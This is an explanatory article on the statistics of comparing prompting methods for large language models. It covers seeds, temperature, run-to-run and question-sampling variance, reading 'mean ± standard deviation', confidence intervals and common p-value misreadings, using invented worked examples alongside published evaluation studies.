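# Statistically Sound Comparisons of Prompting Methods for Large Language Models: Seeds, Variance, Paired Tests and Multiple Comparisons

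## What does it mean to say that one prompting method beats another?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user sends it a prompt, which usually contains a question and some instructions, and the model writes a reply. Changing the instructions can change the reply, so researchers work hard to find instructions that produce more correct answers. A prompting method is a general way of instructing a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. A wording is a specific text that carries out the method. For example, "Let's think step by step" and "Show your working, then answer" are two wordings of the same method.

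To show that one prompting method beats another, researchers usually give a model the same questions under each method and report the percentage of correct answers for each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that the industry tends to print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether chance could explain the lead. Judging such a lead requires some knowledge of how models produce answers and a decision about what "beats" should mean.

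### Direct answers, reasoning and votes

The simplest method is direct prompting, which asks for only the answer. The main alternative is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited these steps by placing solved examples before the real question. One example was about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In the direct version, the example gave only the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought version, it first worked out that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next problem was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the direct example and 9, the correct answer, after the worked one. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, worked examples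 more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) added majority voting to chain of thought. They had a model answer each question many times and took the most frequent final answer. With 40 replies per question, voting raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

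Averaging scores over repeated runs measures a method more precisely, while taking a majority vote over repeated replies creates a different method with a different accuracy. The two are easy to confuse because both involve asking the same question several times. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, its average score over many runs settles near 0.6, but a majority vote over five independent replies is right 68% of the time. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single reply.

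The direct answer is hard to define, because many models reason in writing whether or not anyone asks them to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 openly available models to give the final answer without any working, and the models answered at length about a third of the time. The researchers also enforced a direct answer by writing its opening themselves and cutting the model off a few words later. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 8.0 percentage points from chain of thought when the researchers only requested a direct answer, and 16.2 points when they enforced it. A reported gain from chain of thought therefore has no definite meaning unless researchers also say how they obtained the direct answer.

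### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and a run is one pass of a method over all the questions. Benchmarks can be small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, but GPQA Diamond has only 198. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as a standard test for leading models. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry and have four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

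Accuracy is one of several scoring rules, and the choice of rule can determine which prompting method wins. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put every GPQA Diamond question to two OpenAI models 100 times under each of four wordings. They scored the results under three rules, which counted a question as passed if the model was right in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. Under the all-100 rule, GPT-4o scored 8.6 points higher with a prompt that prescribed the answer's format than with one that did not. Under the at-least-51 rule, the lead was 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce.

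### Where chance enters

A model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A different pick early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

A setting called the temperature controls how the software picks a token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. At any other temperature T above 0, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 55% and 45%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

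Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise, because doing so can change the score itself. If a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions varies evenly from one third to certainty, its expected accuracy at temperature 1 is 67%. At temperature 0 the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if the chance was below, so its accuracy rises to 75%. When two prompts are tested at different temperatures, the difference in their scores may therefore come partly from the temperature.

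The draws come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. If the seed, model, software and hardware stay the same, the generator repeats its choices and the model can repeat its replies. Runs with different seeds are separate samples of the model's behaviour. Papers also use "seed" in other ways. Wei and colleagues averaged results for Google's LaMDA models over five random seeds, where each seed meant a different order of the worked examples. Because decoding was greedy, the spread of those five scores would reflect sensitivity to example order and not token sampling.

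Greedy decoding does not always make a model repeatable. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but their two models still answered many questions correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Both models were accessed through an API and ran on the provider's servers. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a conference post, lists hardware among the causes of such variation and finds that evaluators often treat models as if the same input always gave the same output.

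### Two prompts, 200 questions, five runs

A comparison of prompting methods produces a table with one entry for each method, question and run. The entry is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Take an invented case. A researcher has two prompts, A and B, each a single wording of its own method. The benchmark has 200 questions, and the researcher runs each prompt five times on the same model, which makes 2 × 200 × 5 = 2,000 entries. The totals for each run are:

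| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, accuracy | 70.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Prompt A, correct answers | 140 | 143 | 138 | 141 | 142 | 140.8 |
| Prompt B, accuracy | 73.0% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Prompt B, correct answers | 146 | 144 | 149 | 147 | 145 | 146.2 |

Prompt B leads by 2.7 points, or 27 more correct replies in 1,000. Its worst run is above A's best. Is the gain real?

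The totals don't show how the two methods differ on individual questions. B may have picked up five or six questions that A always missed, or it may have done better than A on 40 questions and worse on nearly as many. Both are possible with real models. In the data of Meincke and colleagues, a polite and a commanding wording had similar overall scores on GPT-4o, yet the polite wording was right 61 percentage points more often on one question and 63 points less often on another. The full table shows these per-question differences, and the choice of test for the 2.7-point difference depends on them.

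### Better on what?

The answer also depends on which claim the researcher makes. Under each claim, some things are fixed and the rest are a sample that could have come out differently.

| Claim | Held fixed | Treated as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| B is better on these exact questions | questions, model, wordings | replies |
| B is better on questions of this kind | model, wordings | replies, questions |
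| B's method is better across tasks and models | the two methods | replies, questions, wordings, tasks, models |

For each question, each prompt has some probability of producing a correct reply on a single run. The true gain on these exact questions is B's probability minus A's, averaged over the 200. Five runs give only an estimate of this gain because each reply is a random draw, but with enough runs the researcher could make the estimate as precise as needed. The uncertainty comes from run-to-run variance, which is the variation in scores that arises because the model answers the same questions differently each time. The Meta researcher Wang (2025) calls this prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang sees few uses for a claim that covers only a fixed set of questions. Such a claim suits a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a set of open problems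 that matter in their own right.

Most readers care about questions that the benchmark does not contain. Miller therefore treats the benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of questions, and the true gain becomes the average gain over that population. The measured gain then also depends on which questions were sampled, and another 200 questions of the same kind might have suited A better. This is question-sampling variance, which Wang calls data noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same reply to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52, so the second is certainly better on those questions. But the number right in a fresh set of 100 would typically vary by about 5 either way, so a lead of 2 is no reason to expect the second model to win on the next hundred. More runs would not help, since every run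 would return the same scores.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, builds the same distinction into a formal model. It separates benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. NIST notes in its announcement of the work, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two analysts could therefore correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same table of results if one is comparing benchmark accuracy and the other generalized accuracy.

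The larger population is an assumption, and a slightly odd one, because few benchmarks are random samples from a pool of questions. GPQA Diamond, for example, includes only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. "Questions of this kind" then means roughly the questions that the same people would have produced by the same procedure, which may differ from the questions a user has in mind.

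The example gives the least support to the broadest claim, the one about tasks and models, because it samples only one model, one benchmark and one wording of each method. More runs or more questions would not change that. In the early papers, gains varied with both the model and the task. Wei and colleagues found that chain of thought helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that the gain was tiny or negative on the easiest arithmetic problems. Wang and colleagues tested majority voting on arithmetic and measured gains of about 3 to 7 points on a model with 20 billion parameters and up to 24 points on a much larger one.

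Results still vary with newer models. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found that chain of thought produced a median gain of only 0.7 points. They also compared the gains for every pair of models. Enforcing a direct answer instead of requesting one reversed which model gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs on their three main benchmarks. A result for one model is weak evidence about another, and rewording either method's prompt could also change which method does better.

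### Standard errors, p-values and power

The standard deviation describes the spread of individual values. For the five scores of prompt A it is about one point, so a single run typically scores about a point above or below the average. The standard error describes the uncertainty of an estimate, such as a mean score or the 2.7-point gain. It is the standard deviation the estimate would have across many repetitions of the whole study. What counts as a repetition depends on the claim. If each repetition collects new replies to the same questions, the standard error reflects only run-to-run variance. If the questions are new too, it also includes question-sampling variance, so the standard error of the 2.7-point gain is larger.

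A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. In an illustration by Miller, a fictional model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions with a standard error of 0.7 points, which gives an interval from 64.1% to 66.9%. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value over many studies that meet the procedure's assumptions.

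A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. The null hypothesis also depends on the claim, and could be equal accuracy on these 200 questions or equal accuracy over all questions of the kind. The researcher then computes a test statistic, often the gain divided by its standard error, which measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. One of these assumptions is that nobody chose the result for presentation because its p-value was small. If a researcher tries ten wordings of B and writes up only the best, this assumption is false and the printed p-value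 no longer has its stated meaning.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, 100 comparisons between equally good prompts will produce about five false positives. Power is the probability of a significant result when a true gain of a given size exists. A study with 80% power to detect a gain of three points will miss such a gain one time in five.

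### Common misreadings

People at every level of training get these definitions wrong. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. In one study that presented six false statements about a significant result, 80.0% of methodology instructors and 89.7% of research psychologists got at least one wrong.

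The p-value for a comparison of two prompts is calculated by assuming that they are equally good, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that they are, though it is often misread that way. Using a threshold of 0.05 also does not mean that any given significant result has a 5% chance of being false. Suppose a team tests 100 new prompts against an old one at this threshold, with 80% power in each test. If 10 of the new prompts truly help and the other 90 make no difference, the team can expect 8 correct discoveries and 4.5 false positives (5% of 90), so more than a third of its significant results would be false.

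A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two prompts are equally good. A large gain can fail to reach significance in a small study, and the confidence interval shows when this is possible. For example, an interval from −1 to +9 points is compatible with both no gain and a very useful one. In work by Fidler that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% of students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when it was presented as a significance test, against 13% when it was presented as a confidence interval. However, many readers wrongly think a printed 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Once computed, an interval either contains that value or does not, and assigning a probability to this requires further assumptions about which gains were plausible beforehand.

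Statistical significance also doesn't show that a gain is large. With enough questions and runs, a gain of a tenth of a point will be significant, even though it is too small to justify rewriting prompts. In a Spanish survey covered by the same review, 35.2% of 418 academic psychologists believed that a significant result implies an important effect.

A small p-value in one study does not guarantee a small one in the next. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power. The chance that both reach significance is at best 64%, and the chance that exactly one does is 32%. So when one paper reports a significant gain for a prompting method and another does not, the two may have measured the same gain.

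## How much do scores change between runs, and what does "mean ± standard deviation" show?

In the invented example, prompt A scored between 69.0% and 71.5% in five runs over the same 200 questions. Papers usually condense such scores into a mean, a number after a "±" and a note such as "averaged over five seeds". The number and the note are both unclear on their own, because the number can be any of several statistics and a seed can control several things.

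### What a seed can change

| The seed controls | What differs between runs | What the spread of scores describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | the replies | run-to-run variance for one model and one prompt |
| Worked examples | the prompt | sensitivity to which examples the prompt contains, or to their order |
| Choice of questions | the test | question-sampling variance as well as run-to-run variance |
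| Training | the model | how much the score would change if someone trained the model again |

A paper that reports results from five seeds has to state what the seeds changed. If they changed only the token sampling, the results don't show whether another set of worked examples would have produced the same score.

Variation between training seeds is the least relevant kind for a study of prompts. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random numbers they started from. Averaged over 21 checkpoints during training, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.4 points on GSM8K, 1.1 on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and 2.2 on COPA (100 questions about cause and effect). These figures help a developer choose between two training recipes, but they don't measure how much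 one finished model's score changes when it answers the questions again. The paper calls its measure "seed variance", although it is a standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

A single paper can use "seed" in two senses. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check each step of its own reasoning. They used only one training seed, which they list as a limitation, because training took about five days on 16 processors. Their appendix reports results over 16 seeds, but these are 16 separate sets of replies from that one trained model.

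### Repeated runs on small benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how token-sampling seeds affect scores on three mathematics benchmarks. AIME'24 and AMC'23, which come from American school competitions, have 30 and 40 questions, and MATH500 has 500. They ran nine openly available models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each. They compared trained models rather than prompting methods, but the scores of two prompts tested on these benchmarks would also vary with the seed.

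One paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Scores vary most on the two small benchmarks, AIME'24 and AMC'23, where a single question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively, so one or two lucky answers can change a ranking.

The top of that range, 15 points, is too high for a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, its score varies most when it has a 50% chance of getting each one right, and the standard deviation is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. In a later part of the same study, most standard deviations on AIME'24 are between 2 and 9 points, with ten runs per model. On MATH500, with three runs, most are below 2. The 15 points may be the gap between a model's best and worst runs, since 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15. Even the smaller figures are large enough to matter. With a standard deviation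 of 5 points, two single runs of the same model differ by more than 5 points about half the time.

Xu and colleagues got a similar result in their 16-seed check. They collected 128 replies to each question and split them into 16 groups of eight, scoring each group separately. The scores averaged 27.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and 62.3% on an 83-question version of AMC'23, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. These scores look much steadier than those in the larger study, mainly because each one averages eight replies per question. The standard deviation for a single run, with one reply per question, would be about 2.8 (√8) times as large, or 5.7 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

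The check also affects how to read another of their results. A variant of their training method scored 64.2% on AMC'23, against 60.5% for the original, an apparent gain of 3.7 points. But the 60.5% came from one group of eight replies, and the original averaged 62.3% over all 16 groups. Nearly half of the apparent gain therefore came from using a group in which the original scored below its average. Xu and colleagues did not regard the variant as a robust improvement.

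Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, tried to improve reasoning by altering a model's internal activations as it answers. They ran Qwen3 models and models derived from Llama eight times on each benchmark. The standard deviation was below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on larger benchmarks such as GSM8K. These are only upper limits, but they fit the expected pattern that scores vary less between runs on benchmarks with more questions.

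### Temperature, hardware and software

Scores also depend on settings such as temperature, which stay the same when a run is repeated with new seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and saw a model's average score change by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. In Miller's true-or-false illustration, temperature 0 raised accuracy, so researchers cannot assume the direction of the effect.

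They also varied top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. This moved scores by up to 8 points. They recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model before comparing models. A researcher comparing prompts would have to tune these settings for both prompts or for neither, because tuning them only for the new prompt gives it an advantage.

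The researchers then ran the same models on five computing clusters with different processors. On AIME'24, the average score differed between clusters by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this difference is probably run-to-run variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages will typically differ by about 4 points, even on identical machines.

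There is less evidence on the effect of software. Evaluation programs differ in how they format the prompt, run the model and pick the final answer out of a reply. Averaged over three runs, two programs gave one model the same AIME'24 score, 26.6%, but gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but the second model's gap was 4.5 points. That gap could be due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as that model's did in their ten-run test, the gap's standard error is about 2.6 points.

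A low limit on reply length also reduced scores, because the software cut the model off before it reached an answer. Such a limit would hurt chain-of-thought prompting more than direct prompting, because chain-of-thought replies are longer. In a side experiment on prompt format, models trained to follow instructions did best with a mathematics-specific instruction in their own chat template, the layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Leaving out the template lowered their scores.

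### Ten runs and a re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They based this number on how much the average score on AIME'24 varied when they averaged between one and ten runs. The average was very unstable with one run, still unstable with two and much steadier with ten.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it falls gradually, with no threshold at ten. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 2.9 points with three runs, 2.2 with five, 1.6 with ten and 0.6 with 64, the number DeepSeek used for its own models. Ten runs are then enough to detect a gain of 10 points but far too few to detect a gain of 1.

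The researchers then re-tested published models under the same conditions. Many of these were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that their developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The scores below are means and standard deviations over ten runs. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
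| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on three benchmarks, including AIME and AMC. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement for these models, for STILL-3 or for Light-R1, which started from a larger DeepSeek model. They judged that II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly on AIME'24 but that the gains did not carry over to AIME'25, a sign of overfitting to the older questions. Among these models, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

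Other kinds of training did better. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains when it started from Qwen2.5 base models, and training on reasoning written by stronger models helped consistently. A prompting gain measured once on 30 questions may vanish when someone repeats the measurement.

### What the number after "±" means

The result for STILL-3 depends on how one reads the "±". For prompt A, with its mean of 70.4%, the sign could introduce at least three different numbers:

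| Statistic | Written as | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 70.4 ± 0.96 | 69.4 to 71.4 | how far single runs typically fall from the mean |
| Standard error over runs | 70.4 ± 0.43 | 70.0 to 70.8 | the uncertainty of the five-run mean |
| 95% confidence interval | 70.4 ± 1.19 | 69.2 to 71.6 | plausible values for the long-run mean on these 200 questions |

To get the standard deviation, one takes each run's distance from the mean, squares it, adds up the five squares (3.70), divides by four and takes the square root, which gives 0.96. Some software divides by five instead, which gives 0.86. Dividing 0.96 by √5 gives the standard error, 0.43. The interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, rather than the usual 1.96, because the multiplier comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the standard deviation being only an estimate from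 five runs.

With 20 runs of prompt A, the standard deviation would probably still be about one point, because single runs would vary as much as before, but the standard error would fall to about 0.2. A small number after the "±" can therefore mean that a method is stable, that the researchers ran it many times, or that they reported a standard error instead of a standard deviation.

A colleague who ran prompt A once more should expect a score between about 67.5% and 73.3%. This range is wider than the confidence interval for the mean because a single run varies more than an average does. None of these figures includes the variance from sampling questions.

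Checking whether two "±" ranges overlap, as readers often do, can be misleading when the ranges show standard deviations. On AIME'24, the starting model's range is 23.9 to 33.5 and STILL-3's is 29.2 to 40.2, so they overlap widely. But each score is an average of ten runs, with a standard error of only 1.5 points for the starting model and 1.7 for STILL-3. The standard error of the difference is therefore 2.3 points (the square root of 1.5² + 1.7²). The measured difference of 6.0 points is 2.6 times as large, which is fairly good evidence that STILL-3 does better on those 30 questions.

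Hochlehnert and colleagues illustrate their scepticism with a chart showing that the newer models' gains fall inside the spread of the starting model's runs. Requiring a gain to exceed that spread is too strict a test for averages of ten runs. But STILL-3's lead of only 1.7 points on AIME'25, less than one standard error, supports their broader doubt about that model.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison, arguing that their results are reliable because the gains are much larger than the standard deviations. For two averages of eight runs, the standard error of the difference is half the standard deviation of a single run, so a gain smaller than the standard deviation can still be convincing. Some of their gains are small even compared with the standard error. One method raised Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA from 50.2% to 51.6%. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the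 upper limit they state, the standard error of this 1.4-point gain is 1 point, and chance could easily account for it.

### How well a few runs measure the spread

A standard deviation computed from only a few runs is a poor estimate of the true one. The table assumes that run scores roughly follow a bell curve. Its last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the computed one.

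| Runs | Multiplier for a 95% interval around the mean | True standard deviation, relative to the computed one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.5 to 6.3 times |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.8 to 1.5 times |

Prompt A's computed standard deviation of 0.96 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.6 to 2.8. Prompt B's five scores also have a standard deviation of 0.96, but so few runs provide little evidence that the two prompts are equally stable.

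In the re-test, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model three times on MATH500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and the nine models derived from it all scored between 84% and 88%, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points. Chance can produce that much variation in the standard deviations even if all ten models are equally variable. Three scores that happened to land close together are therefore weak evidence that the model with "± 0.1" is especially consistent.

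### A better estimate from individual answers

More runs would help, but so would using the 1,000 individual answers we already have from Prompt A's five runs. Unlike the five totals, these answers show which questions came out differently between runs, and Wang uses this information to estimate run-to-run variance far more accurately.

Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of getting question i right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the variance of its score on that question is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and highest, at 0.25, when it is right half the time. If the answers are independent, the variance of the run's accuracy is the sum of these values divided by N², where N is the number of questions.

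The researcher does not know pᵢ but can estimate each question's variance from the repeated answers. If the model answered a question correctly in c of K runs, the estimate is c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)). With five runs, this is 0 if none or all of the answers were correct, 0.2 if one or four were, and 0.3 if two or three were.

Another invented benchmark has 200 questions and five runs. On 130 questions the result is the same every time, 40 questions are right in one or four runs, and 30 are right in two or three. The estimated variances for the individual questions add up to 40 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.3 = 17, so the standard deviation of a run's score is √17 / 200, or 2.1 points. If that is the true value, the standard deviation calculated from five run totals could easily fall anywhere between 0.7 and 3.4 points.

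Wang compared the two approaches in a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on every question. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates based on run totals had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual answers. Estimates from run totals typically missed the true run-to-run variance by about 70%, compared with about 3% for estimates from individual answers. The advantage of using individual answers is smaller when questions are easy or hard. If the chance of success were 90% on every question, the factor would be about 33, which is still a large improvement and requires no extra model calls.

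The method requires sampling to be independent across questions, meaning that a lucky draw on one question doesn't make a correct answer on another more likely within the same run. This normally holds for token sampling when the model answers each question separately. It could fail if the software restarts the random number generator from the same seed at every question. With one-letter answers, the same random number could then push the model towards a less likely option on many questions.

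It fails more seriously for other kinds of seed. Wang notes that training seeds break the condition, since one training run can produce a model that is better on many questions at once. The same is true if a seed picks one set of worked examples for a whole run. Suppose a good set gives the model a 75% chance on each of 200 questions, a bad set gives 65%, and each run is equally likely to use either. The question-level formula would give a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, but the standard deviation of whole-run scores would be about 5.9, because the formula treats each question as if it had its own freshly chosen examples. With this kind of seed, a researcher has to estimate the variation from the run totals, which takes more runs.

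Comparing the two estimates can also reveal a problem. In the re-test, a small Qwen2.5 model trained with the SimpleRL-Zoo method scored 12.0 ± 6.5 on MATH500 over three runs. If its answers to the 500 questions were independent, the true standard deviation at that accuracy could not exceed 1.5 points, and three runs would almost never give 6.5 by chance. Unless the figure is a misprint, something other than token sampling probably changed between those runs and affected many questions at once.

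## How uncertain is a score from a limited set of questions?

Prompt A's five-run mean of 70.4% has a standard error of 0.43 points, which covers only run-to-run variance. A claim about questions of this kind in general must also account for question-sampling variance, which for prompt A is by far the larger source of uncertainty.

### Splitting the variance

Miller derives the combined uncertainty by treating the score on a randomly drawn question as the sum of two parts:

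s = x + e

Here x is the average score the model would get on that question over infinitely many runs, and e is the score of one reply minus that average. For right-or-wrong questions, x is the probability of a correct reply. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time, x is 0.8, and e is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one.

On every question, e averages out to zero. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add:

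variance of s = variance of x + average variance of e

The variance of x is the question-sampling variance, which is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. The average variance of e is the run-to-run variance.

Now suppose a researcher runs the prompt K times and averages the results for each question. The questions stay the same, so x does not change, but the average of K independent values of e has only 1/K of the variance. Averaging over n independently drawn questions then divides the whole sum by n:

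variance of the mean score = (question-sampling variance + run-to-run variance / K) / n

More questions reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the second. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The question-sampling variance is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6, so a single run has a total variance of 1/4 per question. Averaging two runs per question reduces this to 1/6, four to 1/8 and six to 1/9, but more runs can't reduce it below 1/12.

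Miller also describes a way to remove the run-to-run term without extra runs. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the researcher can use the probability the model gives to the correct token as the score. This works for direct prompting when the software reveals those probabilities, but not for chain-of-thought prompting, where the final answer depends on reasoning that varies between replies.

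### The interval for prompt A

To compute a standard error in practice, the researcher first averages each question's results over the runs, giving a score sᵢ for question i, and then applies the general formula, in which s̄ is the overall mean:

standard error = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The question averages differ from one another both because the questions differ and because the replies vary, so this formula includes both kinds of variance without anyone having to separate them. For a single run with right-or-wrong scores, it reduces almost exactly to a simpler one:

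standard error = √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / n ]

Suppose prompt A's question-sampling variance is 0.190 and its run-to-run variance is 0.0185 per question. The run-to-run variance matches the earlier spread between runs, since √(0.0185 / 200) is 0.96 points. With five runs, the variance of the mean is (0.190 + 0.0185 / 5) / 200, or 0.00097. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 64.3% to 76.5%. This is about five times as wide as the interval based on the spread between runs, which was 69.2% to 71.6%.

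Extra runs barely help here. One run would give a standard error of 3.2 points, and even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 3.1. A single run on 400 questions would reduce it to 2.3 points, with less than half as many answers as five runs on 200 questions. Extra runs would help more in Miller's example, where run-to-run variance makes up two thirds of the total variance for a single run, compared with 9% for prompt A. These standard errors apply to one prompt's score. The difference between two prompts' scores on the same questions needs its own standard error, which is often smaller.

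Five replies to one question provide little information about other questions, so prompt A's 1,000 replies should not be treated as 1,000 separate questions. Using the simpler formula with n = 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.4 points, less than half the correct figure. When answers can earn partial credit, the same formula tends to make intervals too wide. If every answer earned exactly half a mark, for example, the scores would have no variance, but the formula would give the largest variance possible. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the formula for partial-credit scores.

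Separating question-sampling variance from run-to-run variance requires a correction. The variance of prompt A's five-run question averages is 0.1937, which includes a fifth of the run-to-run variance, or 0.0037. Subtracting this leaves a question-sampling variance of 0.190. The correction is tiny here but can be essential when run-to-run variance dominates. Wang estimated the question-sampling variance of the difference between two models on MATH500 from five replies per question. Without the correction, the estimates were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

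Published charts can make a score look more certain than it is. Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* finds that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they nearly always extend them one standard error each way. For prompt A, such a bar would run from 67.3% to 73.5%. Readers tend to assume that such a range almost certainly contains the true value, but it does so only about 68% of the time. Doubling the bar's length gives roughly a 95% interval.

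### Lowering the temperature

Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness in replies, but it doesn't necessarily make a score more precise. In Miller's example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the questions are true-or-false and the model answers in one token, temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1. The expected accuracy stays at 50% and the run-to-run variance falls from 1/6 to zero. But the question-sampling variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 because all the chances are now at the extremes, so the total variance is still 1/4.

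For a single run, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, so lowering the temperature gains nothing. With several runs, lowering it makes the average score less precise. On 200 questions, ten runs at temperature 1 would give a standard error of 2.2 points. At temperature 0, the standard error would stay at 3.5 points regardless of the number of runs, because each run would return the same score.

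Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests predictions of what short programs do, fit this account. For differences between pairs of models, the total variance was similar at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but question sampling contributed more of it at 0.2 and run-to-run variation contributed more at 0.8. Lowering the temperature mostly moved variance from the part that repeated runs can reduce to the part they cannot. Miller makes an exception for researchers who want to know how the model performs at the lower temperature, such as those who will use it that way.

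### Related questions

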